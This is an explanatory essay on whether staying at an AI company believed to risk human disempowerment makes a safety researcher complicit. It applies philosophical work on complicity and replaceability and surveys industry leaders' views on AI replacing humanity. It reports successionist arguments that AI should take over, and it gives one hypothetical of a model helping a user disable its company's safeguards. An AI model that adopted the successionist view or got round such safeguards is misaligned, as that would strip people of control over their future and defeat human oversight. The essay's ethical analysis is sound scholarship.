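# Staying inside a dangerous AI project to moderate it: compromise or complicity

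## What choice does the insider face?

Some people who believe their organisation is doing serious harm choose to stay. They reason that the harm will go ahead with or without them, and that a person with scruples and a little influence can reduce it. Officials have given this reason for serving cruel governments, and scientists have given it for staying in weapons programmes. Critics answer that such people contribute their skill and good name to the harm, and often moderate very little. In the 2020s the same argument arose at the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers think the technology could end human control of the future, or human life, and work on it anyway.

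Mara is a fictional safety researcher at a fictional AI company. Its chief executive has told his staff that it would be acceptable for AI to take over from humanity. He does not campaign for this, but he does not think avoiding it is worth slowing down for. Mara thinks such a takeover would be a grave wrong. Her team tests each new model before release and can recommend changes or a delay, but the chief executive decides. She can stay and try to make the company's work less dangerous, leave quietly, or leave and tell the public why.

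The economist Albert Hirschman gave two of these moves their usual names, exit for leaving an organisation and voice for objecting within it. Staying does not always involve voice, since many people stay and say nothing. If Mara resigns and then publishes her reasons, she has chosen exit, and she no longer has access to the models or the meetings when she speaks.

### Contributing to a wrong and reducing it

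The principal wrong is the wrong that the organisation or its leaders commit and others contribute to. Here it is building AI that pushes humanity aside. Complicity means knowingly contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else. Mara can be complicit without wanting the outcome. She knows what the chief executive is prepared to accept, and her work helps him because customers and regulators trust a model more readily once a safety team has tested it. Complicity comes in degrees, and how much her contribution matters is a separate question.

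A mitigator is a person who stays in a harmful organisation to reduce the harm it does. A person can be a mitigator and still fail to reduce the harm, or be complicit in it. Mara may catch a dangerous fault in a model, and the same week's work may help the company sell that model. Most of the difficulty of her position comes from this overlap between mitigation and complicity.

A compromise is an agreement in which each side gives up something it thinks right or important. If the chief executive grants Mara's team two more months of testing, and in return she agrees to keep her objections inside the company, they have compromised. Merely keeping her job is not a compromise, because it involves no agreement.

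The counterfactual difference is the gap between what happens if a person acts and what would happen if they did not. Some made-up numbers show why people in Mara's position find it so compelling. If the chance that AI replaces humanity is 10 per cent if she leaves and 9.9 per cent if she stays, staying lowers it by one in a thousand. If replacement meant the death of all eight billion people, that reduction would save eight million lives in expectation, and her discomfort about the job would look trivial by comparison. But staying might raise the chance by the same amount if her testing lets the company release models sooner, or if her presence reassures people who would otherwise have intervened. The expected loss would then be eight million lives. Nobody can measure a change that small in a probability that uncertain. So Mara cannot decide from the size of the stakes until she has some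 reason to believe that her staying would lower the risk rather than raise it.

### What would count as replacing humanity

Replacement of humanity means that AI systems take over the future and humans either die out or lose all say in it. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, Teslo (2026) wrote in *Handing over humanity* that few people in the industry there welcomed extinction, but many regarded ceding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better possible outcomes. In that outcome, people would live comfortably but no longer set the direction of their civilisation. Critics call support for this outcome "handoverism".

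Ordinary automation falls outside the definition. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew roughly this distinction in November 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he opposes handing government over to AI but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish. The distinction is hard to maintain because a society could hand over one task at a time, each for a good reason, and end up with little left to decide.

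The discussion from here on assumes that replacing humanity without its consent would be wrong, which some thinkers deny. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a group it calls AI successionists, who expect AI to become morally better than people and therefore think it would be wrong to hold it down, even if humans go extinct as a result. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised a symposium for them in New York in September 2025, argues that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that if AI can carry it further than humanity can, people should let it. The article replies that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves.

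The dispute has more than two sides. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) describes people who reject successionism but still want posthumans, meaning radically enhanced or digitised descendants of today's humans, to run the world. Some of them expect ordinary humans to survive alongside the posthumans. Torres thinks this is implausible because posthumans would have no use for people who take up space and resources. Neither camp has given a good answer to whether anyone could consent to such a change on behalf of everyone else.

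### Leaders who want replacement

Mara's prospects depend a good deal on what the people above her want. The best-known defender of replacement is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in March 2025. He argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable.

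Even if all those steps hold, they yield a prediction but no reason to welcome it. Sutton welcomes it because he regards the passage from beings that copy themselves to beings that someone designs as one of the four great stages of the universe, and thinks humans should be proud of bringing it about. His talk abstract, *The future of AI*, recommends embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an October 2025 article in which the writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, and he replied that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. Yet he also told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which puts him closer to Mara, at least on consent, than his reputation suggests.

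Sutton is respected but does not run a leading AI company. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* lists his industry job as research scientist at Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's company, and notes that he once led an Edmonton laboratory for DeepMind, Google's AI division. He is a commentator whose opinions no company's employees have to follow.

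Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is in a different position. In April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he had helped to found. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the conversation to 2015.

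This evidence is second-hand and more than ten years old, and it comes from a litigant whose case relied on the claim that he founded OpenAI to protect humanity. Even in Musk's wording, Page accepted the end of humanity more than he wished for it. Musk's report matters because Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin controlled Google, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which drew on evidence from the same trial. If Musk remembers correctly, one of the two people who controlled a leading AI developer saw nothing wrong with the outcome that Mara fears most.

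If a leader actively wanted AI to replace humans, Mara's work could serve that aim, because a reliable, well-tested system makes a better successor than a faulty one.

### Leaders who do not mind either way

Indifference is less conspicuous. At the New York symposium, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told the Vox reporter that human writing had gone into training the AIs, so the human spirit would live on in them, and that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning living bodies. Verdon very much wants intelligence to grow but is indifferent to whether humans are the ones who have it. He heads a company that aims to build highly efficient computers, though it is not among the leading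 AI developers.

Musk does control an AI company, xAI, which Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes has been acquired by his rocket company, SpaceX. His statements about AI have changed over time. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes him hoping in 2014 that humans were not just a biological bootloader for something else. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. By October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports, he had recast the warning as a possible success, while still voicing concern about safety. Teslo quotes him calling the spread of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". On 1 December 2026, in an interview that Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈*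 (2026) presents in Chinese translation, he said that humans might be only a bootloader but that he was still on the human team, and he hoped that a superintelligent AI would look after people. An employee of his could not tell from these statements which view he would act on in a critical decision.

Mara's invented chief executive belongs in this group. Proof that a model might displace humanity would not sway him much, because he does not see that as a downside. She would have to appeal to things he cares about, such as lawsuits, lost customers or staff he needs resigning.

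### Leaders who oppose replacement and race anyway

The heads of the leading companies, by contrast, commonly say that replacement would be bad, but they accept some risk of it and keep building because others would build in their place. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei's position is similar. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) reports that he said society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security, and acknowledged that there may need to be limits on AI systems that autonomously create new versions of themselves.

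Staff below them have been blunter about the risk. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue what people intend). Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, described Anthropic as "locked in a race". None of the three controls the company, but they describe its reasoning firsthand.

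The belief that nobody can stop the process often affects insiders in the same way as the race. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the industry had largely accepted AI taking over the direction of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people shared the intuition that this was inevitable, without agreeing that it was good. Ball wants them to reject that intuition, and he notes in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), the published version of the lecture, that the view is his own and not necessarily his employer's. One builder at a large AI company told Teslo that permanent human disempowerment was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived.

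It is harder to tell how far these leaders' public opposition reflects their private views. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the industry closely, judges that most AI companies and their leaders know that handing over control is unwanted but have no better plan. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from October 2025, likewise treats successionism as a less common justification for AI work than the idea that it is better for the good guys to build AI.

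Some evidence points the other way, especially about Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cites people familiar with internal discussions who say that some Anthropic employees agree humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, infers support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's denial consistent with his past public statements.

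Everyone in this dispute also has a commercial interest in it. Mills reports that some AI leaders dislike talk of handover because it feeds a public backlash, and Amodei accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Most heads of leading companies probably sincerely prefer a human future, but it is much less clear how much they would give up for one.

This last attitude is the most hopeful for an insider and the easiest to misread. If Mara worked under a leader who held it, they would want the same future but disagree about odds and methods, so a bad test result, or an agreement that also held rivals back, might change his mind. But he could also keep agreeing with her for years while releasing every model on schedule. She would learn more from which of her team's findings had ever delayed a release than from anything he said in an interview.

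## When does working on a wrongful project make someone complicit, and how much?

The most detailed account of what makes someone complicit, and how seriously, is *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin. After Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), gave a health talk in a poor, war-torn country, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and her doubts about that answer prompted the book, according to Hugo Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise, Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to another person's wrong is wrong in itself, but may still be the right thing to do if nothing else would achieve some greater good.

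### The minimum: a knowing contribution

In the chapter *Responsibility for Complicity*, Lepora and Goodin argue that to be complicit, a person need only knowingly contribute to the wrong. The contributor need not share the wrongdoer's aim or act jointly with him. They imagine a wife who drugs her husband so that he sleeps while she meets her lover. A doctor who knows the plan prescribes the drug for a large fee. They consider him complicit even though he does not care about the affair and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another.

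Mara meets this condition, so in Lepora and Goodin's phrase she has "a case to answer", though she may have a good answer. Slim thinks the low threshold is useful because it makes people justify themselves early, before they are too involved in something harmful to withdraw easily.

The lookout and the getaway driver in a bank robbery are co-principals rather than complicit, because their acts are part of the robbery and not just contributions to it. People who contribute nothing to a wrong are not complicit either. Lepora and Goodin's précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise*, gives the example of pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past.

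The line between contributors and co-principals is hard to apply to technical staff. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, treats a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm as a contributor to later abuses, but consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive regime as co-principals. If the wrong is building AI that pushes humanity aside, the engineers who train the model at Mara's company look rather like the consultants. The scores below treat them as contributors because the chief executive decides what to build, but this may understate their complicity.

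### Four factors and a formula

In the chapter *Assessing Acts of Complicity*, Lepora and Goodin make blame a function of four things: how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her own act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes. The online summary gives the arithmetic:

**blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)**

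The formula fits the chapter's text. Lepora and Goodin write that someone who is not responsible for her contribution bears no blame for complicity, which is why responsibility multiplies both terms. They also write that approving of the wrong makes a contributor worse, but that she can be to blame without approving of it, which is why the formula adds a separate term for approval. They call the result *pro tanto* blame, meaning blame for the contribution itself, before weighing the good it did.

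A person's responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing to something and that it was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility, because she was forced. Mara's responsibility is high because she can resign.

How bad a wrong is doesn't depend on how much the wrongdoer is to blame. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. So a chief executive's good intentions do not lower his employees' badness score, because if his models displace humanity, the outcome is as bad as if he had wanted it.

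Contribution has the most parts:

- **Centrality.** Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution if the killing could not have happened otherwise. A back-up assassin is potentially essential, because the first might have missed.
- **Proximity.** Firing the rifle is closer to the death than buying it.
- **Reversibility.** A contribution counts for more if nobody can undo it.
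- **Part in the planning.** A person who makes the plan contributes more than one who follows it, and an eager follower more than a grudging one.

Timing also matters, since condoning a wrong comes after it, and the précis adds frequency as another factor. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would count as more serious in terms of reversibility than offering the same model through a service that the company can switch off.

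### Three jobs at Mara's company

Three people work at the same AI company. An engineer trains the models because she wants the salary and enjoys the technical problems. Like the doctor with the prescription, she has no view about the outcome. Mara tests the models for danger. A spokesman presents the company to the public and adopts whatever his chief executive believes.

The numbers below are invented. Responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, and badness and shared purpose from 0 to 10. Badness is 10 in every case. Mara has the highest responsibility score because she has read the test results. The spokesman has the lowest because he understands the models least, although he could have asked about them.

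| Job | Responsibility | Contribution | Blame if the leader wants replacement | Blame if he does not mind | Blame if he opposes it but races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Testing it for danger | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Speaking for the company | 0.7 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 |

The engineer's score comes entirely from her contribution. The model can't exist without training, and her work comes early but is hard to undo. She scores zero for shared purpose under every leader, so the leader's opinions don't affect her score.

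The spokesman contributes least, and most of his score comes from shared purpose. Shared purpose rates 9 out of 10 under a leader who wants AI to replace humanity, because the spokesman wants that too. It rates 5 under an indifferent leader, who doesn't seek replacement, because both are willing to let it happen. It rates 2 under a leader who opposes replacement but races anyway, because they share only the belief that the company must stay ahead whatever the risk.

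The opposite is true of Mara. She shares no purpose with a leader who wants replacement or does not mind it, so her score is her contribution alone. A leader who fears replacement as she does is more likely to persuade her. If he convinces her that the company must win the race, she gets the same 2 points as the spokesman, and her blame rises from 3.0 to 5.0. Their shared wish to keep humanity in charge adds no points, because only wrongful purposes count. A sympathetic employer can therefore be the most likely to persuade a mitigator to share the purpose she came to restrain.

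### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz, whose book *Complicity* appeared in 2000, would give less weight to the contribution column. He argues that people who act in groups can be answerable for harm they made no difference to and events they could not control, contrary to what people ordinarily assume. In a talk that *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes, he discussed the Allied firebombing of Dresden. About 1,000 aircraft took part, and 999 would have killed just as many civilians, so each crew could truthfully claim to have made no difference. But a crewman who concluded that the deaths were no concern of his would seem morally defective.

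Kutz's complicity principle makes a person accountable for a group's wrong if she intentionally participates in it, whatever difference she makes. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, discusses Kutz's cases about employees. An engineer who designs control modules for a large company, and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines, is complicit even if he is sceptical of the company's aims. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. She protests that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

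"I only test the models" is much the same protest. Pre-release testing makes sense as a step towards release, so on Kutz's view Mara is accountable for what her company does even in a year when her tests change nothing. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, goes further and argues that knowing participation is enough to make someone complicit.

Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz conflates participating in a project, which people do from inside, with contributing to it, which they can do from outside. A supplier who sells Mara's company its chips, knowing what they are for, contributes to the project without participating in it. The two accounts are closer on Dresden than they look, because the thousandth bomber, like the back-up assassin, would have mattered if enough of the others had failed.

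Pauer-Studer finds a different weakness in Kutz's argument, which relies on Miriam being psychologically unable to sustain her denial. Some people deceive themselves well enough to sustain one for a whole career. Pauer-Studer would ask whether an employee's description of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims that define the organisation. This test is harder to pass through self-deception. If Mara describes her job as keeping dangerous models from the public, but none of her findings could ever stop a release, her description is false even if she sincerely believes it.

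### Adding to the wrong while subtracting from it

The table leaves out the faults that Mara catches. Deducting them from her contribution would be natural, and her score would then fall below zero if she prevents more harm than she enables.

Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, argues that the harm someone prevents does not cancel the harm they contribute to. He applies Lepora and Goodin's four factors to two lawyers who stayed in the Nazi state. One drafted persecution laws and fought for clauses that shrank the number of victims. Luban holds that this man causally contributed to the evil, even though the laws would have been harsher without him and his contribution could therefore be called negative. He thinks it would be "insane to deny causation" merely because someone else would have written the same or worse.

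Suppose Mara discovers that a new model will help a user disable the company's own safeguards. The engineers fix the fault and she signs the report. A government department that had been hesitating to buy the model does so after reading the report. Mara has made the model safer, but she has also led more people to depend on it.

Lepora and Goodin consider the harm she prevented in a separate judgement about whether contributing was right on balance. Even if it was, she still bears some blame for contributing. Luban uses Bernard Williams's term "moral remainder" for what a person still owes or regrets after doing wrong for a sufficient reason.

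A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will reply that only the net effect matters. Luban grants that results may show staying to be the right choice, but he thinks motives and self-deception matter too, and he also assesses character, which Lepora and Goodin leave out of their formula. Even a consequentialist could accept a practical reason for his refusal to subtract the good someone does from the harm they contribute to. If Mara thinks only about the net effect of her work, she can use a good month of testing to excuse anything else she does for the company. Judging the good and the harm separately gives her a reason to stop the sales team quoting her report, however many faults she has caught.

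### The Rwandan refugee camps

Lepora and Goodin applied their account to a dilemma that had divided MSF. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the murder of between 800,000 and one million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. As a mainly Tutsi rebel army took the country, the defeated government's soldiers and officials fled to Zaire and Tanzania, taking hundreds of thousands of civilians with them. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026), a history published by MSF, documents how men responsible for the genocide came to run the camps. They controlled the food lists, diverted aid, terrorised refugees who wanted to go home, and prepared to retake Rwanda. One aid coordinator estimated that Katale camp, with 220,000 people on its register, held no more than 140,000.

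In the chapter *Organizational Complicity*, Lepora and Goodin identify the principal wrong as the use of refugees as a human shield for the killers. Aid agencies were complicit, though they neither planned nor committed this wrong, because they knew, or should have known, that the camp leaders would siphon off supplies and gain power from dealing with them. Their contributions differed in weight. Setting up camps that mixed militias with civilians was essential to the wrong, because the militias could not otherwise have sheltered there. Supplying food and water during the cholera epidemic was at most potentially essential, and only if the militias diverted the supplies and might have needed them to succeed.

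MSF's national sections agreed that the situation was intolerable but not on what to do about it. Their coordinators met in the Rwandan capital, Kigali, on 14 October 1994 and allowed six weeks for lobbying before reassessing. Three field coordinators later noted that the meeting had set no specific criteria for withdrawing. On 28 October the French section's board voted to leave all the camps within a month. Its teams left Zaire in November and Tanzania in December.

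The French section considered the medical emergency over. Dominique Martin, a programme manager in Paris, wrote that getting a census and similar reforms would not be enough, because MSF's presence would still strengthen the legitimacy of the killers. This concerned the section more than the theft of aid. Fiona Terry, who coordinated the French programme in Tanzania, agreed on the moral point but warned Paris that it would have little impact if the French section left by itself. The Dutch and Spanish sections in Tanzania wanted to take over its clinics immediately.

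The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed. They thought the refugees still needed care and that more could be tried to weaken the leaders' control. José Antonio Bastos, MSF Spain's coordinator in Tanzania, recalled the dilemma of whether to punish the innocent for the mistakes of the guilty, since a population of 400,000 refugees might include some 50,000 militiamen. The Belgians tried to reduce the leaders' control over aid, while the Dutch gathered evidence for lobbying.

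On 2 November, 15 organisations, including the French, Belgian and Dutch sections, warned that their staff were becoming "unwilling accomplices" and threatened to withdraw. That month the agencies in Zaire also asked the UN Security Council, without success, for an international police force to separate the killers from the refugees. In July 1995 the Belgian and Dutch sections, seeing no improvement, decided to end their programmes too, and did so at the end of that year.

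Lepora and Goodin conclude that medical and logistical help was right at the height of the cholera epidemic. They think agencies should refuse to help where the harm they contribute to would outweigh the good, and that telling the two situations apart takes careful evaluation. The sections could not settle that evaluation. Even Bernard Pécoul, the French section's director and a leading advocate of withdrawal, later said that the emergency had been over in Tanzania but far from over in the other camps.

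Some Dutch staff argued that they were not really supporting the killers because they gave medical care, not food. In effect, they were claiming a low contribution score. But a more exact measure of blame would not have settled the dispute, which was mostly about how badly the refugees still needed MSF, what its presence meant, and whether pressure from inside could still work.

### Problems with the numbers

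Mara's case exposes a flaw that the camps do not. With badness at 10 and an indifferent chief executive, the spokesman is more to blame than she is, by 4.9 to 3.0. If badness rises to 100, which is not excessive for the end of humanity, and everything else stays the same, Mara scores 30 and the spokesman 17.5. The order flips because badness multiplies contribution but not shared purpose, and neither has a natural unit.

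A comparison between two people holds in any units only if one scores at least as high as the other on both of the products the formula adds. Under the racing leader, Mara scores higher than the spokesman on both, so she is more to blame whatever the units. Under the other two leaders, the engineer is more to blame than Mara whatever the units, because neither employee shares a wrongful purpose and the engineer's much larger contribution outweighs her slightly lower responsibility. The table's other comparisons between employees depend on the units chosen. Lepora and Goodin present the formula as a decision heuristic, a rough aid to judgement, and it is reasonable to use it to identify which factor a person's defence relies on.

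Lepora and Goodin's account is harder to apply to the replacement of humanity, which may never happen, because they built it for wrongs that people commit. It can handle uncertainty about whether Mara's work will matter, since it counts a contribution that someone "made (or might make)". To account for uncertainty about the harm itself, she could multiply its badness by its probability. At 10 per cent, her score under the indifferent leader falls from 3.0 to 0.3, while the spokesman's falls only from 4.9 to 3.64, because the part of his score that comes from his attitude stays the same. It seems odd that uncertainty about the future should give opinions so much more weight relative to deeds.

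A better fix is to redefine the principal wrong as exposing people to a risk of replacement without their consent. The company already does this, whether or not the catastrophe follows. Mara would still have to decide how bad it is to impose such a risk, which the formula can't determine.

Slim, who admires the book, calls the framework "a bit clunky" and expects some readers to find it too liberal or too consequentialist, because they would rule out working with certain regimes or industries altogether. Critics also worry that the account blames people for things they merely happened to cause. If an aid agency stocks a warehouse in a peaceful country and a warlord unexpectedly invades and empties it, the agency has helped his war without doing anything blameworthy. The responsibility factor deals with this case, since Lepora and Goodin hold that nobody can be expected to have known what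 she could not have known. It helps less if the agency foresaw a small chance of theft. In a 2016 reply to Peter French and Steven Ratner, also called *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin acknowledge that disagreements remain but concentrate on developing their own analysis.

Lepora and Goodin argued that a doctor should respect a torture victim's request for treatment even if treating him makes her complicit in the torture. In *Complicity and torture* (2017), Henry Shue accepts that contributing to a wrong without sharing its purpose can sometimes be right, but he points out that some torture aims to reduce its victims to an infantile state, in which they may be unable to make such a decision. Lepora and Goodin reply in *On complicity and compromise*, in the same issue, that refusing treatment on those grounds would abandon the victim. It might also reinforce the torturers'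 message that he is helpless, which would make the doctor complicit through her refusal.

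## Does it count that someone worse would take the job?

If Mara resigned, her company would replace her, possibly with someone who tested the models less carefully. People who stay in harmful organisations often defend themselves by saying that someone worse would take their place. Bernhard Lösener, who drafted race laws for the Nazi state, said that a party zealot would have replaced him. The philosopher Bernard Williams devised the best-known test of this argument in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973).

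### George and the weapons laboratory

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist is not keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue without George, and that the job would go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably push the work along faster. He is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

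A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, will think it obvious that George should accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams traced this answer to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference in itself who does the research. Williams thought it did, because each person is specially responsible for what he himself does.

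Williams's argument about integrity builds on this. Some of a person's aims are mere tastes, while others are commitments he has built his life around. A utilitarian has to treat George's opposition to these weapons as one satisfaction among many, which George should give up whenever doing so would produce a better outcome overall. Here it would do so only because of another man's plans. If the rival had been lazy, George could have kept his principles. Williams thought it absurd to demand that someone set aside a deep conviction for such a reason, and called the demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". By integrity he meant the unity between a person's convictions and his actions.

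George's judgement that the job is wrong matters more than the distress that expresses it. If taking the job were right, his guilt would be irrational by utilitarian standards, and a utilitarian could give it little weight. But counting his distress as an unpleasant experience doesn't answer the judgement behind it.

Williams accepted that it may sometimes be right to do something terrible to prevent something worse. In his companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visiting botanist shoots one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that the botanist should shoot, but wrong that George should take the job. He did not fully explain the difference, but suggested asking how much it matters that the people at risk are actual and present, rather than hypothetical, in the future or elsewhere.

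Mara's case has features of both. The catastrophe she fears may never happen, and no particular people are about to be killed, which makes her more like George. But the possible loss is far greater than in either story, and Williams thought someone who rejects utilitarianism could consistently, and perhaps sensibly, accept that awful enough consequences can override any principle.

### What consequentialists reply

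Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, argued that consequentialism need not defeat itself by alienating people from their commitments. *The Alienation Objection* explains that Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living a life with good results but is not especially concerned with thinking like a consequentialist. George might be such a person. A chemist with a settled horror of weapons research may do more good over a career than one who reconsiders the question at every job offer. A consequentialist could therefore want George to keep that horror, even if it led him to refuse a job he should have taken. On this account, his refusal is understandable and even admirable but still wrong, whereas Williams thought it was right.

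Another reply denies that there is a conflict. George presumably opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people. If fewer people would suffer with him in the laboratory, the concern that makes him recoil from the job is also a reason to take it. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2014) argues along these lines that integrity does not require people to act on a commitment that rests on a mistake. His example is Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity than he would have by refusing such work. In *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, Ashford (2000) likewise argues that, as the world now is, any conception of integrity worth valuing commits people to extremely demanding obligations.

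This reply works if George is committed to there being fewer chemical weapons, but not if he is committed to not making them himself. A doctor who refuses to take part in executions isn't mistaken about her own values, and she need not change her mind when she learns that her substitute is clumsier. MacAskill grants, for the sake of argument, that Williams was right about George.

George would do good by working slowly, and so doing his paid job worse than his rival would. Oskar Schindler, another of MacAskill's examples, similarly ran his munitions factories for the Nazis inefficiently on purpose, while using the money to save 1,200 Jews. By contrast, Mara does good by doing her job well, and she can do it openly. Her daily work expresses her convictions even if the company's product does not, so staying threatens her integrity less than taking the job would threaten George's. Her position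 would be much closer to his if she joined the model-training team in order to slow it down.

### What replacement does and does not excuse

People who say that someone else would do the job may mean that they cause less harm than it seems, that they do nothing wrong, or that they have a positive reason to stay. These claims need separate arguments.

The claim about harm is the easiest to defend. MacAskill imagines a charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. The same subtraction applies to harm. An engineer at a petrochemical company adds to emissions only by the amount she causes beyond what her replacement would have caused.

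80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, once taught a simple version of this argument and sometimes used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. Benjamin Todd, another co-founder, withdrew that version and apologised for it in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He wrote that being replaceable makes someone's true impact smaller than it looks, but that this doesn't tell us how much smaller. If the true impact is half the apparent one, a person in a very harmful job still does a lot of harm.

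An act can still be wrong even if someone else would otherwise have done it. In Todd's example, a hitman is about to shoot someone, and it would still be wrong for another person to shoot the victim first. MacAskill also refuses to defend what he calls "reprehensible careers", such as those of hitmen, concentration camp guards and child traffickers.

For less extreme jobs, though, he thinks the objection from harm can disappear. Suppose Sophie takes the petrochemical job, causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, and gives much of her salary to the poor. Some people are better off and nobody is worse off. The people climate change hurts most would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation. For a similar reason, the captives begged the botanist to accept the captain's offer. The hitman's victim, by contrast, gains nothing if someone else does the killing. The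 objection disappears in the better cases because the people at risk benefit, and replacement matters only because it makes that benefit possible.

Mara's position is unusually strong on this point. MacAskill also discusses a financial trader whose trades hurt different people from those whom whoever would otherwise have had her job would have hurt, so some of them can complain that she made them worse off. The replacement of humanity would affect everyone. If Mara makes it less likely, she does so for everyone, so nobody can say that she moved the danger onto them. By Luban's reasoning, though, she would still be contributing to that danger.

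Someone has a positive reason to stay only if their successor would do worse. MacAskill accepts such reasons. His trader has one if she can avoid the most damaging trades, even if the job pays no more than a harmless one. But this is in tension with the claim that Mara does little harm by staying because her successor would do the same things. She does much good only if her successor would act differently. Both claims can be true if they concern different parts of the job. For example, anyone's signature on a safety report might reassure customers, while few people could find the faults that she finds.

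80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, a later analysis that MacAskill co-wrote, is more cautious than his paper. By default, it advises against jobs that directly cause significant harm, even for people who expect to do more good overall and think someone else would otherwise take the job. Such jobs can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to take similar work. People also tend to overestimate the benefits, especially when they gain money or status from the job.

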